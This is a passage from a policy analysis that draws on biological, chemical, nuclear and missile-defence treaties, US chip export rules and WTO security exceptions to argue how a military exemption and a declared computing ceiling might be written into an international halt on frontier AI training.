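The existence of this programme is well documented. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Its exact scale is less certain, because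 many of the details come from defectors. The US government says Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

The permission did not make any of this lawful, and a government willing to break the convention on that scale would probably have broken a total ban too. But the permission made the evidence harder to interpret, because vaccine factories and weapons factories both need fermenters and live pathogens.

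The American case is more ambiguous. On 4 September 2001 the New York Times journalists Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad disclosed three secret projects:

- In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. It lacked a fuse and other parts that a working bomb would need.
- In Bacchus, the Pentagon assembled a small germ plant in Nevada from equipment that anyone could buy, to learn whether a terrorist group could do the same unnoticed. The plant produced harmless bacteria.
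- In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate an anthrax strain that Russian scientists had engineered, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

The government said all three were defensive, and no public evidence connects them to an offensive programme. Their legality remains disputed, especially that of the bomb. Article I permits agents and toxins for protective purposes, but a separate paragraph bans weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", with no exception for protective work. Defenders of the project could argue that a model built for tests was not designed for hostile purposes. Critics said it was still designed as a weapon, whatever the CIA meant to do with it.

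No court or inspectorate could settle the question. Decades earlier, when Switzerland reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment the convention covered, the United States itself had objected that states should not make such decisions unilaterally, according to the ICRC.

The secret projects also affected the prospects for inspections. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft protocol that would have added visits and investigations to the convention. Officials told the New York Times that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason. A state that is already doing secret work under an exemption has something to lose from later inspections, so a halt should have its inspection rules in place before exempt work begins.

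A halt that allowed military training "for protective purposes" would have the same weakness as Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention. A ministry could train a model to break into networks and claim that it was only testing its own defences, so drafters should state whether developing an offensive capability to test defences counts as protection.

### One tonne of chemical agents

Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists the most dangerous chemicals, including sarin and mustard gas, which have few or no peaceful uses. A state may make or keep them only for "research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes". It may hold no more than 1 tonne in total at any time and acquire no more than 1 tonne in any year. Even within these limits, it must be able to justify the types and quantities it holds.

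The convention also restricts equipment. Most production must take place at a "single small-scale facility" that the state designates. The text from India's National Authority for the CWC limits each reaction vessel there to 100 litres and the larger vessels together to 500 litres, and rules out equipment set up for continuous production. One other site may make up to 10 kg a year for protective work. A government building a wartime stockpile would need a different plant, which inspectors or foreign intelligence might notice.

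These rules give military work less privacy than civilian work. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare it, but this exemption does not cover protective work. States have to declare their small-scale facility in advance and report each year on what it makes. UK government (2016) guidance says that any declared Schedule 1 production facility is subject to inspection, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out. States must also report on their protective programmes, which OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) covers in a separate section.

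No public evidence shows that a facility declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention has supplied a weapons stockpile. The one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals that each member state may hold for permitted purposes is tiny compared with the roughly 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons that member states destroyed under inspection, finishing in July 2023. The inspections probably helped, but many armies already saw little military value in chemical weapons. Demand for frontier AI is much stronger, so the same rules might come under more pressure in a halt.

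**Schedule 1 did not originally include the nerve agents known as Novichok**, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret. In March 2018 someone used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury. The poisoning was still illegal, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but the tonne limit and the declaration rules apply to listed chemicals.

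In 2019 the member states added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, the first change to the list since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The OPCW (2020) explained that the existing declaration rules would apply to them. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill, and the OPCW found in his samples a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not itself listed.

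Lawful protective work also complicated the argument over who was responsible in Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it and named several other countries, including Britain and the Czech Republic, as possible sources of the poison. The Czech president, Miloš Zeman, then said that a Czech military laboratory had made and destroyed a small amount of a related agent in 2017. His statement gave Russia an alternative story, though it was not evidence that the poison came from that laboratory. The OPCW confirmed which chemical the attacker had used but did not say who had made it. The finding that Russia was responsible therefore comes from Britain and its allies, who support it with considerable police evidence. Russia still disputes it.

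Negotiators of a halt could adopt the stricter treatment of military work by requiring defence ministries to report even the small training runs that civilians may carry out without permission. The one-tonne limit is harder to adopt, because an army needs many tonnes of nerve agent to fight a war, but a ministry needs to train a dangerous model only once and can then copy the weights. A limit on military computing would have to be low enough to prevent even one frontier run.

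### Submarine fuel outside nuclear inspection

Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have promised not to make nuclear weapons and have placed their nuclear material under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspection arrangements called safeguards. The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses of nuclear material, such as fuelling a submarine's reactor. According to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, an IAEA committee wrote paragraph 14 of the model safeguards agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), to deal with this gap.

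Under paragraph 14, a state may "exercise its discretion" to use material for a military activity the NPT does not forbid, even if that material would otherwise be under safeguards. The state must tell the IAEA what the activity is and promise not to make nuclear explosives with the material. It must also keep the agency informed of how much material is outside safeguards and what it is made of. The state and the agency must then agree on an arrangement, but the agency's agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The agency can therefore negotiate about timing and reporting, but it can't refuse because it objects to the military use, such as powering a submarine.

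Carlson (2021), a former head of Australia's safeguards office, stresses that safeguards lapse only while nuclear material is in the permitted military use and apply again as soon as it returns to peaceful use.

No state has yet completed such an arrangement, though the provision is more than 50 years old. Canada planned a fleet of nuclear submarines in 1987 but cancelled it two years later. Three countries were in talks with the IAEA in late 2026:

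- **Australia** announced in September 2021 that it would acquire nuclear submarines through AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States. It wants eight, with the first due in the early 2030s. In June 2026 its talks with the IAEA were still going on, according to Australian Permanent Mission, Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026). They covered such basic matters as how to define the area in which inspectors would account for the material. The IAEA had meanwhile taken environmental samples at relevant sites in Australia.
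- **Brazil** is building its own submarine and reactor. Its safeguards agreement, which it shares with Argentina, has a similar provision in Article 13. Brazil made its first proposal in May 2022. By September 2024 inspectors had tested a way to check the design of a prototype reactor on land without exposing secrets, according to IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024). Talks continued in May 2026, the Delegation of Brazil's *Statement by the Permanent Representative of Brazil to the Conference on Disarmament* (2026) reported.
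- **South Korea** formally asked to begin talks in September 2026 and held the first technical meeting on 8 October. The two sides expect to continue throughout 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*.

Much of the risk depends on the fuel. Brazil and South Korea intend to use low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb without further enrichment. Australia's submarines will use weapons-grade uranium. Rauf (2026) notes in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* that the IAEA treats 25 kg of such uranium as enough for one weapon. By that measure, every 1,000 kg of Australia's fuel would be enough for 40 weapons.

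Australia will receive the fuel inside welded reactors that never need refuelling, and has promised not to open them, enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. Both the design and the promises make diversion difficult. Rauf, a former IAEA official who calls paragraph 14 a loophole, asks whether a later government could reverse those promises.

Australia, Britain and the United States deny exploiting a gap. In the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), they argue that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval reactors and that the provision keeps the reactors "within the safeguards framework". China disputes this and wants the IAEA's member states to discuss the rules together. The three partners insist that a state may negotiate with the agency directly and confidentially. They agree that the finished arrangement will go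 to the IAEA's Board of Governors "for appropriate action", a phrase that leaves open whether the board could reject it.

No state has yet used the permission to remove material from safeguards, so nobody can say whether it helps states acquire the means to build weapons. But it can affect policy even before a state uses it. In 2013, for example, Iran's nuclear chief suggested that submarines might one day require uranium enriched to around 50%, far above the level that power stations need.

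Pressure from suppliers may do more than a treaty's text to prevent misuse of an exemption. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not provide nuclear material if the talks with the IAEA went badly. Countries that export advanced chips could put similar pressure on a ministry with an exemption.

Negotiators should settle the terms of any exemption before a halt takes effect, since Australia's talks were unfinished after five years. The exemption would also need stricter checks than those in paragraph 14. When uranium returns from military use, inspectors can measure it and look for losses, but chips come back unchanged whatever they were used to train, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing while they were away.

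### Research on missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Each side could deploy interceptors on land at two sites, later reduced to one. The treaty set no limit on research, and its rules on development and testing depended on the type of system:

- For fixed systems on land, the deployment limits did not apply to equipment "used for development or testing, and located within current or additionally agreed test ranges". Each side could have up to 15 launchers at those ranges.
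- For systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, each side promised "not to develop, test, or deploy" them at all.

The wider ban was meant "to decrease the pressures of technological change", according to the commentary on the treaty reproduced by Fredsakademiet, a Danish peace organisation. The ban did not define the boundary between research and development. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that forbidden development began when a prototype moved from the laboratory to field testing. He put the line there because the two sides checked on each other mainly with satellites, which could see a test range but not the inside of a laboratory.

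**The 1985 dispute.** In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences, including lasers in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such new systems. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had prepared the legal case.

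Sofaer relied on two passages. Article II defined an ABM system as one "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Lasers were not on that list, so on his reading the ban on space-based systems did not cover them. Agreed Statement D covered future systems "based on other physical principles" and provided that limits on them "would be subject to discussion" (The Christian Science Monitor, *ABM Treaty excerpts*, 1985). Sofaer concluded that the United States had to hold discussions before deploying such a system, but not before developing and testing it.

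His opponents started from the same definition. Article II defined an ABM system by its function, countering strategic missiles in flight, and then listed its parts. They took the word "currently" to mean that the list was only an example from 1972. On this reading, a space-based laser that shot down missiles was an ABM system, so neither side could develop or test it, and Agreed Statement D applied only to new kinds of fixed land-based systems.

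The narrow reading had better support. Smith defended it, and Senator Sam Nunn reached the same conclusion in 1987 after reviewing the negotiating record. But Paul Nitze, another of the 1972 negotiators, came to accept the broad one. Within days of McFarlane's interview, the administration promised to follow the narrow reading in practice but still claimed the broad one was correct. Congress later refused to fund tests that the narrow reading prohibited, and the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993.

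American missile defence improved anyway, mostly through work that both readings of the treaty allowed. In June 1984 an Army interceptor launched from Kwajalein, a Pacific test range that the treaty permitted, hit a dummy warhead in space. The United States left the treaty in June 2002 and placed its first new interceptor in a silo in Alaska about two years later. It is hard to judge how much time the permitted tests saved, because spending and political support also increased.

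Where the treaty's limits on location were precise, they were easier to check than the boundary of research. Each country had to put new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, so that they could not guide a defence of the interior. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft, but its location and orientation suggested it was for missile warning. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

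The rule on test ranges was vaguer because the treaty did not name them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet delegation said in May 1972 that the two sides already had a common understanding of which ranges existed. Three years later the Soviet Union installed a new radar on the Kamchatka peninsula. With no agreed list to check, the United States asked whether this was a new range, and the Soviet Union replied that the site had been a test range all along.

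A halt that banned "training" but allowed "research" would cause a worse dispute, because most AI experiments involve some training. Drafters should set the boundary at a measurable amount of computing, count related training runs together, and define forbidden systems by what they can do as well as by the methods in use when the halt begins.

### The four kinds of limit compared

| Permission | What it limits | Who checks | Did forbidden capability grow? | Main point in dispute |
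|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological agents | Purpose | No inspectorate | Yes, in the illegal Soviet programme | Whether the American projects were lawful, and whether Russia's programme ended |
| Chemical agents | Purpose, quantity and place | OPCW inspectors | No public evidence at declared sites | How far low military demand explains the success |
| Submarine fuel | Purpose, while the material is in military use | IAEA, on terms still under negotiation | Too early to say | Whether the provision is a loophole |
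| Missile defence | Stage of work and place | Each side, mainly by satellite | Yes, mostly through permitted research and tests | Where research ended |

A limit on an activity's purpose is the weakest kind when no other limit accompanies it, because it depends on what a government intends. The Soviet Union claimed that Biopreparat made medicines and that the Krasnoyarsk radar tracked spacecraft. Outsiders exposed the radar fairly quickly because its location broke a rule regardless of its purpose, but they needed defectors to understand Biopreparat.

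Limits on quantity and place would be useful in a halt. A state could list its large clusters by address, and inspectors could measure the computing they supply. Neither limit would expose a hidden cluster, just as inspecting a declared chemical facility does not reveal a secret one. A limit on the stage of work suits AI less well. The ABM Treaty could allow laboratory work fairly safely because a missile defence had to leave the laboratory before anyone could rely on it, whereas a model can be finished and ready to use without leaving the data centre.

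The four cases can't prove which wording works, because the technologies differ and governments had many other reasons for what they did. The chemical rules do suggest a way to combine the limits, though. A permission in a halt might read, "A Party may post-train existing models to defend its networks, only at the site listed in Annex B, using no more than 10²³ FLOP a year in total, with inspectors measuring use." A ministry could lie about its purpose, but the site restriction and compute cap would still limit what it could train there.

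## What export controls and trade law show about security exceptions

A training ban is easier to enforce if its parties also control who gets AI chips, so a halt would probably borrow from export law. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, for example, would let parties buy chips under monitoring and bar sales to everyone else. American export rules already let defence bodies receive chips that a company could not get without a licence. World trade law goes further and lets a state set aside its trade obligations for security reasons, but states disagree about who decides when this is allowed.

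### How American export rules treat governments

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a control list of sensitive goods. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them.

Whether an exporter needs a licence for a listed item depends on the destination and the buyer. Until November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one for any destination if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or certain other restricted countries.

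Licence exceptions let an exporter ship without applying, as long as the shipment meets published conditions. The exception for governments is called GOV. The June 2026 text, in eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, covers several kinds of shipment for the US government:

- Any federal agency, civilian or military, may receive items for its official use.
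- Contractors' staff may use the same provision for technical or managerial work, but only inside a government facility or under a government employee's direct supervision.
- An exporter with a government contract may ship to an American person or company abroad if only the agency will use the items.
- The Pentagon or the Energy Department may authorise a shipment by official written request.

Suppose a supplier wants to send eight servers, containing 64 H100 chips in total, to Kuwait. That is four times the computing power the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored facilities. A shipment to a private data-centre company there would need a licence, which Commerce could refuse. But if the US Army ordered the same servers for its own base in Kuwait, the supplier could use the licence exception GOV and ship them without a licensing officer's approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's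 *Part 740* rules out many licence exceptions for AI chips sent to countries for which they need a licence, but keeps the part of GOV that covers the US government.

| Recipient in Kuwait | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Private data-centre company | Yes | Kuwait is a restricted destination |
| US Army base | No | Official use by a US agency |
| American contractor serving only the Army | No, if the exporter has a government contract | Only the agency will use the servers |
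| The same contractor serving its own customers | Yes | The use is no longer solely the government's |
| Kuwait's armed forces | Yes, unless a US government programme or written request covers the shipment | GOV's provision for allied governments does not cover AI chips sent there |

The rule on contractors' staff would be useful in a halt because a company that trained a model in its own data centre, under its own managers, would not qualify, even with a defence contract. GOV also requires new authorisation before anyone resells or transfers items shipped on an agency's behalf, unless an exception in the rule applies. A halt could apply the same condition to chips that leave an exempt programme.

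The written-request provision would be dangerous to copy because it sets no limit on quantity and doesn't require the Pentagon to give a reason. If a halt had an equivalent, a defence ministry could exempt a cluster of any size with one letter. GOV's provision on official use is safer in one respect, because it does not authorise an export that a statute forbids. This is another reason to enact a halt by statute.

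Arms exports have a similar exemption, which *Export Authorizations Pertaining to the U.S. Government* identifies as section 126.4 of the State Department's arms regulations. It covers transfers by or for the US government. For large sales to foreign governments, the president must normally notify Congress and wait, but can skip the wait by declaring an emergency. In May 2019 the Trump administration used this power for 22 arms transfers worth about $8 billion, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and cited the threat from Iran. The State Department's inspector general later found that the declaration had met the legal requirements, but did not assess whether there had been an emergency, a term the law does not define. A halt that let an official waive the ban in an undefined emergency would give reviewers equally little to check.

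### Discretion over AI chips in 2026

The government can loosen a licence requirement without changing the control list. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The H200 stayed on the list and still needed a licence, but officials became willing to grant one. According to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now classes both as Chinese military companies.

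By May the suppliers had not sent any of these chips, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. But an H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so Tencent's share alone would have exceeded the 100,000-chip cluster that could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in three days. If a halt relied on export licences to keep chips from an army, a policy change in one department could undo it.

In November, by contrast, the administration restricted remote access. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad that held chips the companies could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives such companies a "significant volume" of computing. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to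 the countries that need licences, with an exclusion for American-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the threshold for "significant" at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days. A limit on the number of chips therefore also needs a limit on how long anyone may train on them.

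It is uncertain whether BIS has the power to regulate rented computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it this power. A halt should expressly cover rented computing. Otherwise, a ministry could stay within a limit on the chips it owns while training on rented ones.

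The rule has one carefully written exception, for systems that recommend products or content to users. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the systems must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that purpose, and that using the exception requires a report. A halt could use the same wording for narrow military tools, because a general model would not meet the design requirement even if a ministry used it for only one task.

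The Commerce Department can currently allow or block advanced chip exports without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role. Its latest version would also permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, according to Lau and colleagues. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track their processors' locations.

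A scandal at Nvidia strengthened support for these bills in November. House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a growing consensus on limits, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 1 December lawmakers were still trying to attach the bills to the annual defence bill. If Congress bans some exports outright, the Pentagon will need a statutory exception for any shipment the ban covers. Negotiators of a halt could likewise require a legislative vote for military waivers, though a legislature can't easily debate a secret programme.

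### National discretion in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996, coordinates export controls among 42 states, including the United States and Russia but not China. It is not a treaty. Its members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each applies them through its own laws. Under the founding document, the decision to approve or refuse a sale is the "sole responsibility of each Participating State".

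Members also share information about the licences they refuse. If one member approves a sale that another has recently refused, it may have to tell the others. They can't block the sale, but the disclosure rule discourages members from quietly taking business that another member refused.

Leaving decisions to each government makes the Wassenaar Arrangement easier to join, and its control lists give countries a common technical vocabulary. But members decide by consensus, so one state can delay a change to the lists. American officials have complained that Russia has done so since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States controls AI chips through entries on its own list. A similar arrangement could help the parties to a halt agree on which chips to count. It would be a poor way to regulate exempt programmes, because each government would approve its own.

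### What "it considers necessary" means

The best-known security exception in international law is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), signed in 1947 and now administered by the World Trade Organization (WTO). The article, as quoted in *The Russia* (2019), allows a state to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in listed circumstances. These include trade in nuclear materials, trade in arms and supplies for armed forces, and action "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

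The dispute is over how much of the clause the words "it considers" cover. Under the broad reading, the state decides everything, including whether there is an emergency. Under a narrower reading, the state decides what is necessary, but others may check whether one of the listed circumstances exists. According to Lashyn (2019), there was almost no case law on the article before 2019.

In 2019 a WTO panel ruled on a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. Since January 2016 Russia had stopped Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan from crossing the Ukraine–Russia border by road or rail. Russia replied that there had been an emergency since 2014 and that the national-security exception in Article XXI was totally "self-judging", as HSF Kramer's *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* (2019) recounts. It asked the panel to note that it had invoked the article and go no further. The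 United States, a third party to the dispute, also argued that panels could not review such claims.

The panel rejected this argument. It held that the article requires an "objective evaluation" of whether a state has met its conditions, as Mayer Brown (2019) explains. The panel then divided the decision between itself and the state:

- The panel decides whether there is a war or other emergency, and a mere political or economic quarrel is not enough.
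- The state defines its own essential security interests, but must do so in good faith and explain them.
- The state decides whether its action is necessary, but the action must be at least plausible as a way to protect those interests.

Russia met all three conditions. The panel found that Russia's relations with Ukraine amounted to an emergency and that the transit ban was plausibly connected to that emergency. It rejected Russia's argument about who decides whether the exception applies, but found no breach, according to *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a case note in a law journal.

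A 2020 case showed that a pretext can fail even this lenient test. Saudi Arabia had cut ties with Qatar, and a panel accepted that there was an emergency and that Saudi Arabia could stop a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it found no plausible security reason for refusing to prosecute a company that was pirating the broadcaster's programmes.

### The steel tariffs and Washington's answer

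In 2018 President Trump put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, arguing that imports threatened national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each complained to the WTO, and in December 2022 panels ruled for all four. The United States had cited a worldwide glut of steel and aluminium, but the panels held that this was not serious enough to count as an emergency in international relations.

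The Biden administration, which had kept many of the tariffs, rejected the rulings. It said the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member's judgement about its own security, and it did not intend to remove the tariffs. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because the United States had blocked appointments for years. The rulings could not take effect while the appeals were pending. In 2025 Trump raised the steel tariff to 50%.

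The United States made the same argument when China complained to the WTO in December 2022 about American semiconductor controls. It replied that national security was not a matter for WTO dispute settlement.

### Choosing a clause for a halt

An exemption could let each state judge its own needs, with a clause such as "A Party may conduct training that it considers necessary for its essential security interests." This version would be the easiest for great powers to accept, and a ministry would not have to explain secret work to a rival. Its defenders can also point out that states invoked Article XXI, the GATT's security exception, fairly rarely for 70 years, although many thought nobody could review its use. The International Court of Justice held in a 2008 case between Djibouti and France that a state must use even a self-judging clause in good faith.

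But states' restraint in using trade exceptions is a weak guide to how they would use exceptions to an AI halt. A frontier model might bring a lasting military advantage, which rivals would most likely answer by training their own, while a tariff usually brings a modest benefit and can be met with other tariffs. Good faith is also hard to test when a state's reasons are secret. Drafters should be especially careful with another part of Article XXI, which lets a state withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests, because in a halt it could let a ministry refuse every request from an inspector.

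**The exception applies only in listed circumstances.** The ban would stay in force at other times, and other states can often see for themselves whether the circumstances exist. But "war or other emergency" is too broad for a halt. Russia has been fighting in Ukraine since 2022, and the United States fought Iran in 2026, so both could probably have claimed the exception this year. The exception would also do little for a country in a sudden war, because a large training run takes months, so a ministry would have a reason to declare an emergency early.

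A better trigger for the exception would be an inspectorate's finding that another party had broken the training ban. This would let states respond to cheating without making the exception available in every war. It would work only if the inspectorate could detect cheating and reach a finding quickly, and a state that distrusted the inspectorate would still want a right to withdraw.

**Others can review the claim.** Review gives them a reason to believe that an exemption is not a pretext. The main objection is that great powers will not accept review, and American behaviour gives this some support. After the International Court of Justice decided in 1984 that it could hear Nicaragua's case over American support for rebels there, the United States stopped taking part and in 1985 ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. In 2018 the court ordered the United States to ease some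 sanctions on Iran under a treaty between the two countries, and the United States announced the same day that it would leave the treaty.

The steel dispute suggests a different risk, that a great power will stay in an agreement but ignore or disable its reviewer. After the 2022 rulings, the United States stayed in the WTO, kept the tariffs and appealed to a body that could not hear the appeals. Great powers have, however, accepted outside checks on military work when the limits were specific. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspectors into declared military sites. Reviewable exceptions may therefore drive great powers away less often than critics claim.

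WTO review would also be far too slow for a halt. Ukraine began its case in September 2016 and got a ruling in April 2019, and the steel cases took more than four years. An exempt programme could finish several frontier models in that time, and a ruling could not undo what its engineers had learned. A training run should therefore stay forbidden until reviewers have finished checking the claim for an exemption.

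The 2019 panel's way of dividing the decision would suit a check of this kind. The state would decide what its security requires, which is the judgement great powers are least willing to give up. A technical body would confirm that the listed trigger had occurred, that the proposed run was a plausible response to it, and that existing models could not do the job. If a great power refused even this, negotiators could let it decide for itself whether a run was necessary, but fix the amount of computing in the treaty so that the state could not raise it on its own.

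## Setting a declared ceiling on military computing

A declared ceiling is an upper limit, known to the other parties to a treaty, on how much AI training a military may do. The treaty has to state a number and define what it counts. No state had accepted such a ceiling by early December 2026, so its design has to be inferred from draft agreements, older arms limits and arithmetic. These suggest limiting both the training each model receives and the total for each year, and lowering the limits annually as training methods improve.

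### Purpose or quantity

Drafters could limit what a military trains models for, how much it trains, or both. A purpose limit such as "only to defend networks" lets a ministry work at whatever scale the job needs, but it relies on the ministry's own account of the job.

Outsiders can judge a quantity more easily than a purpose. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words, and cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the cap, relying on seismic estimates that many scientists thought were too high. Because the dispute was about a measurement, the two countries were able to narrow it in 1988 by each measuring a test at the other's site. A ceiling can also restrict what the permitted quantity is used for, as the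 one-tonne limit on chemical agents does.

The military ceiling should probably be no higher than the civilian threshold. A ceiling ten times the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow a run as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training, so a skilled ministry could train close to the frontier.

A ceiling of 10²⁴ would still be useful to a ministry. Under the MIRI draft, a trainer seeking approval for a run above 10²² must give the coalition's technical body access to all the training code and data. An exemption could remove the approval requirement and keep the 10²⁴ ceiling.

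### What to count

Each of the available measures controls something different:

- **FLOP per run** is the closest guide to what a single model can do, but it doesn't limit the number of runs. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete about 1,300 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, enough to test a great many new methods.
- **FLOP per year** limits experiments as well. At the companies Denain and Wu studied, final runs took roughly 10% to 23% of research computing. A yearly total of 10²⁴ would therefore probably keep the final run to between 1 and 2.3 × 10²³. A ministry with good methods already could put the whole total into one run, however.
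- **Chips** are easy for a visitor to count, but the same chips can train a new model or run an old one.
- **Electrical power** is the easiest to measure from outside the building. But newer chips do more with each watt. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack draws about 120 kilowatts and has the computing power of about 180 H100s, which would need roughly twice as much. A power limit would loosen whenever a ministry replaced its chips.

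The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and capped each fleet's total tonnage. A ceiling on military computing could similarly limit both the computing used in each training run and the total used each year.

The treaty also has to define an operation. Scher and colleagues would count a run's operations both in their original format and as 16-bit equivalents, and use the higher figure. A run of 10²⁴ 8-bit operations would then count as 10²⁴, although it is equivalent to only half as many 16-bit operations. This rule would cover the formats left out of Miotti's 2023 treaty, which counts only 32-bit operations.

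### Why a chip limit is not enough

Suppose drafters want to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by restricting how many chips a ministry may own. Eighty H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would reach it in a year of continuous work at 40% utilisation:

80 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

With 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is about twice as fast, 40 chips would be enough.

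Eighty chips would be far too few for ordinary military use of existing models. At one byte per parameter, one copy of a model as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro fills the memory of about 20 H100s, so 80 could hold at most four copies. If the chips ran at 10% of peak speed while generating text, which is a guess, they could process about 80,000 tokens a second. The Pentagon built GenAI.mil for three million staff, and an equal share for each would be about 2,300 tokens a day, enough for the model to read and write about 1,700 words, which one long intelligence report would use up.

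A limit of 1,000 chips would still be tight for a large military, but those chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. That is 13 times the training limit and more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took. No single chip limit allows normal use of existing models and also prevents large training runs.

A ceiling therefore needs a limit on each run and checks on what the chips are doing. A ministry could keep a small training site and a much larger, separate group of chips that only runs existing models. A training site with about 160 H100-equivalents would supply 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year at 40% utilisation. Scher and colleagues note that training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow network cables could help keep the larger group from training. New methods might remove that difference, so the treaty should let inspectors change the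 technical rules if they do.

### One number or a share of each party's chips

A ceiling could be the same for every party, or a percentage of the chips each party owns. A percentage would suit states with large armed forces and many chips, particularly the United States. It would also reward states for building more data centres. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips, a rough guide to how many there are, has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a percentage ceiling would allow about four times as much computing after one year, unless the halt also limited chip production.

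Nobody knows the precise size of each stock, either. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. A state with hidden chips would have to choose between declaring them to get a larger allowance and keeping them secret. Its rivals would suspect it of exaggerating its declared stock.

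Unequal limits can also cause resentment. The Washington treaty let Britain and the United States each have five tons of battleships for every three of Japan's. Japanese naval leaders resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. China might likewise object to a ceiling that reflected America's lead in chips.

An equal limit per model is easier to defend, because the danger from a model doesn't depend on the size of the country that trained it. Yearly totals matter less and could differ between countries. If they are equal, drafters should consider how many parties will receive an allowance. Twenty allies with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would have 4 × 10²⁵ in total, nearly twice the compute used to train GPT-4, so the treaty should forbid pooling.

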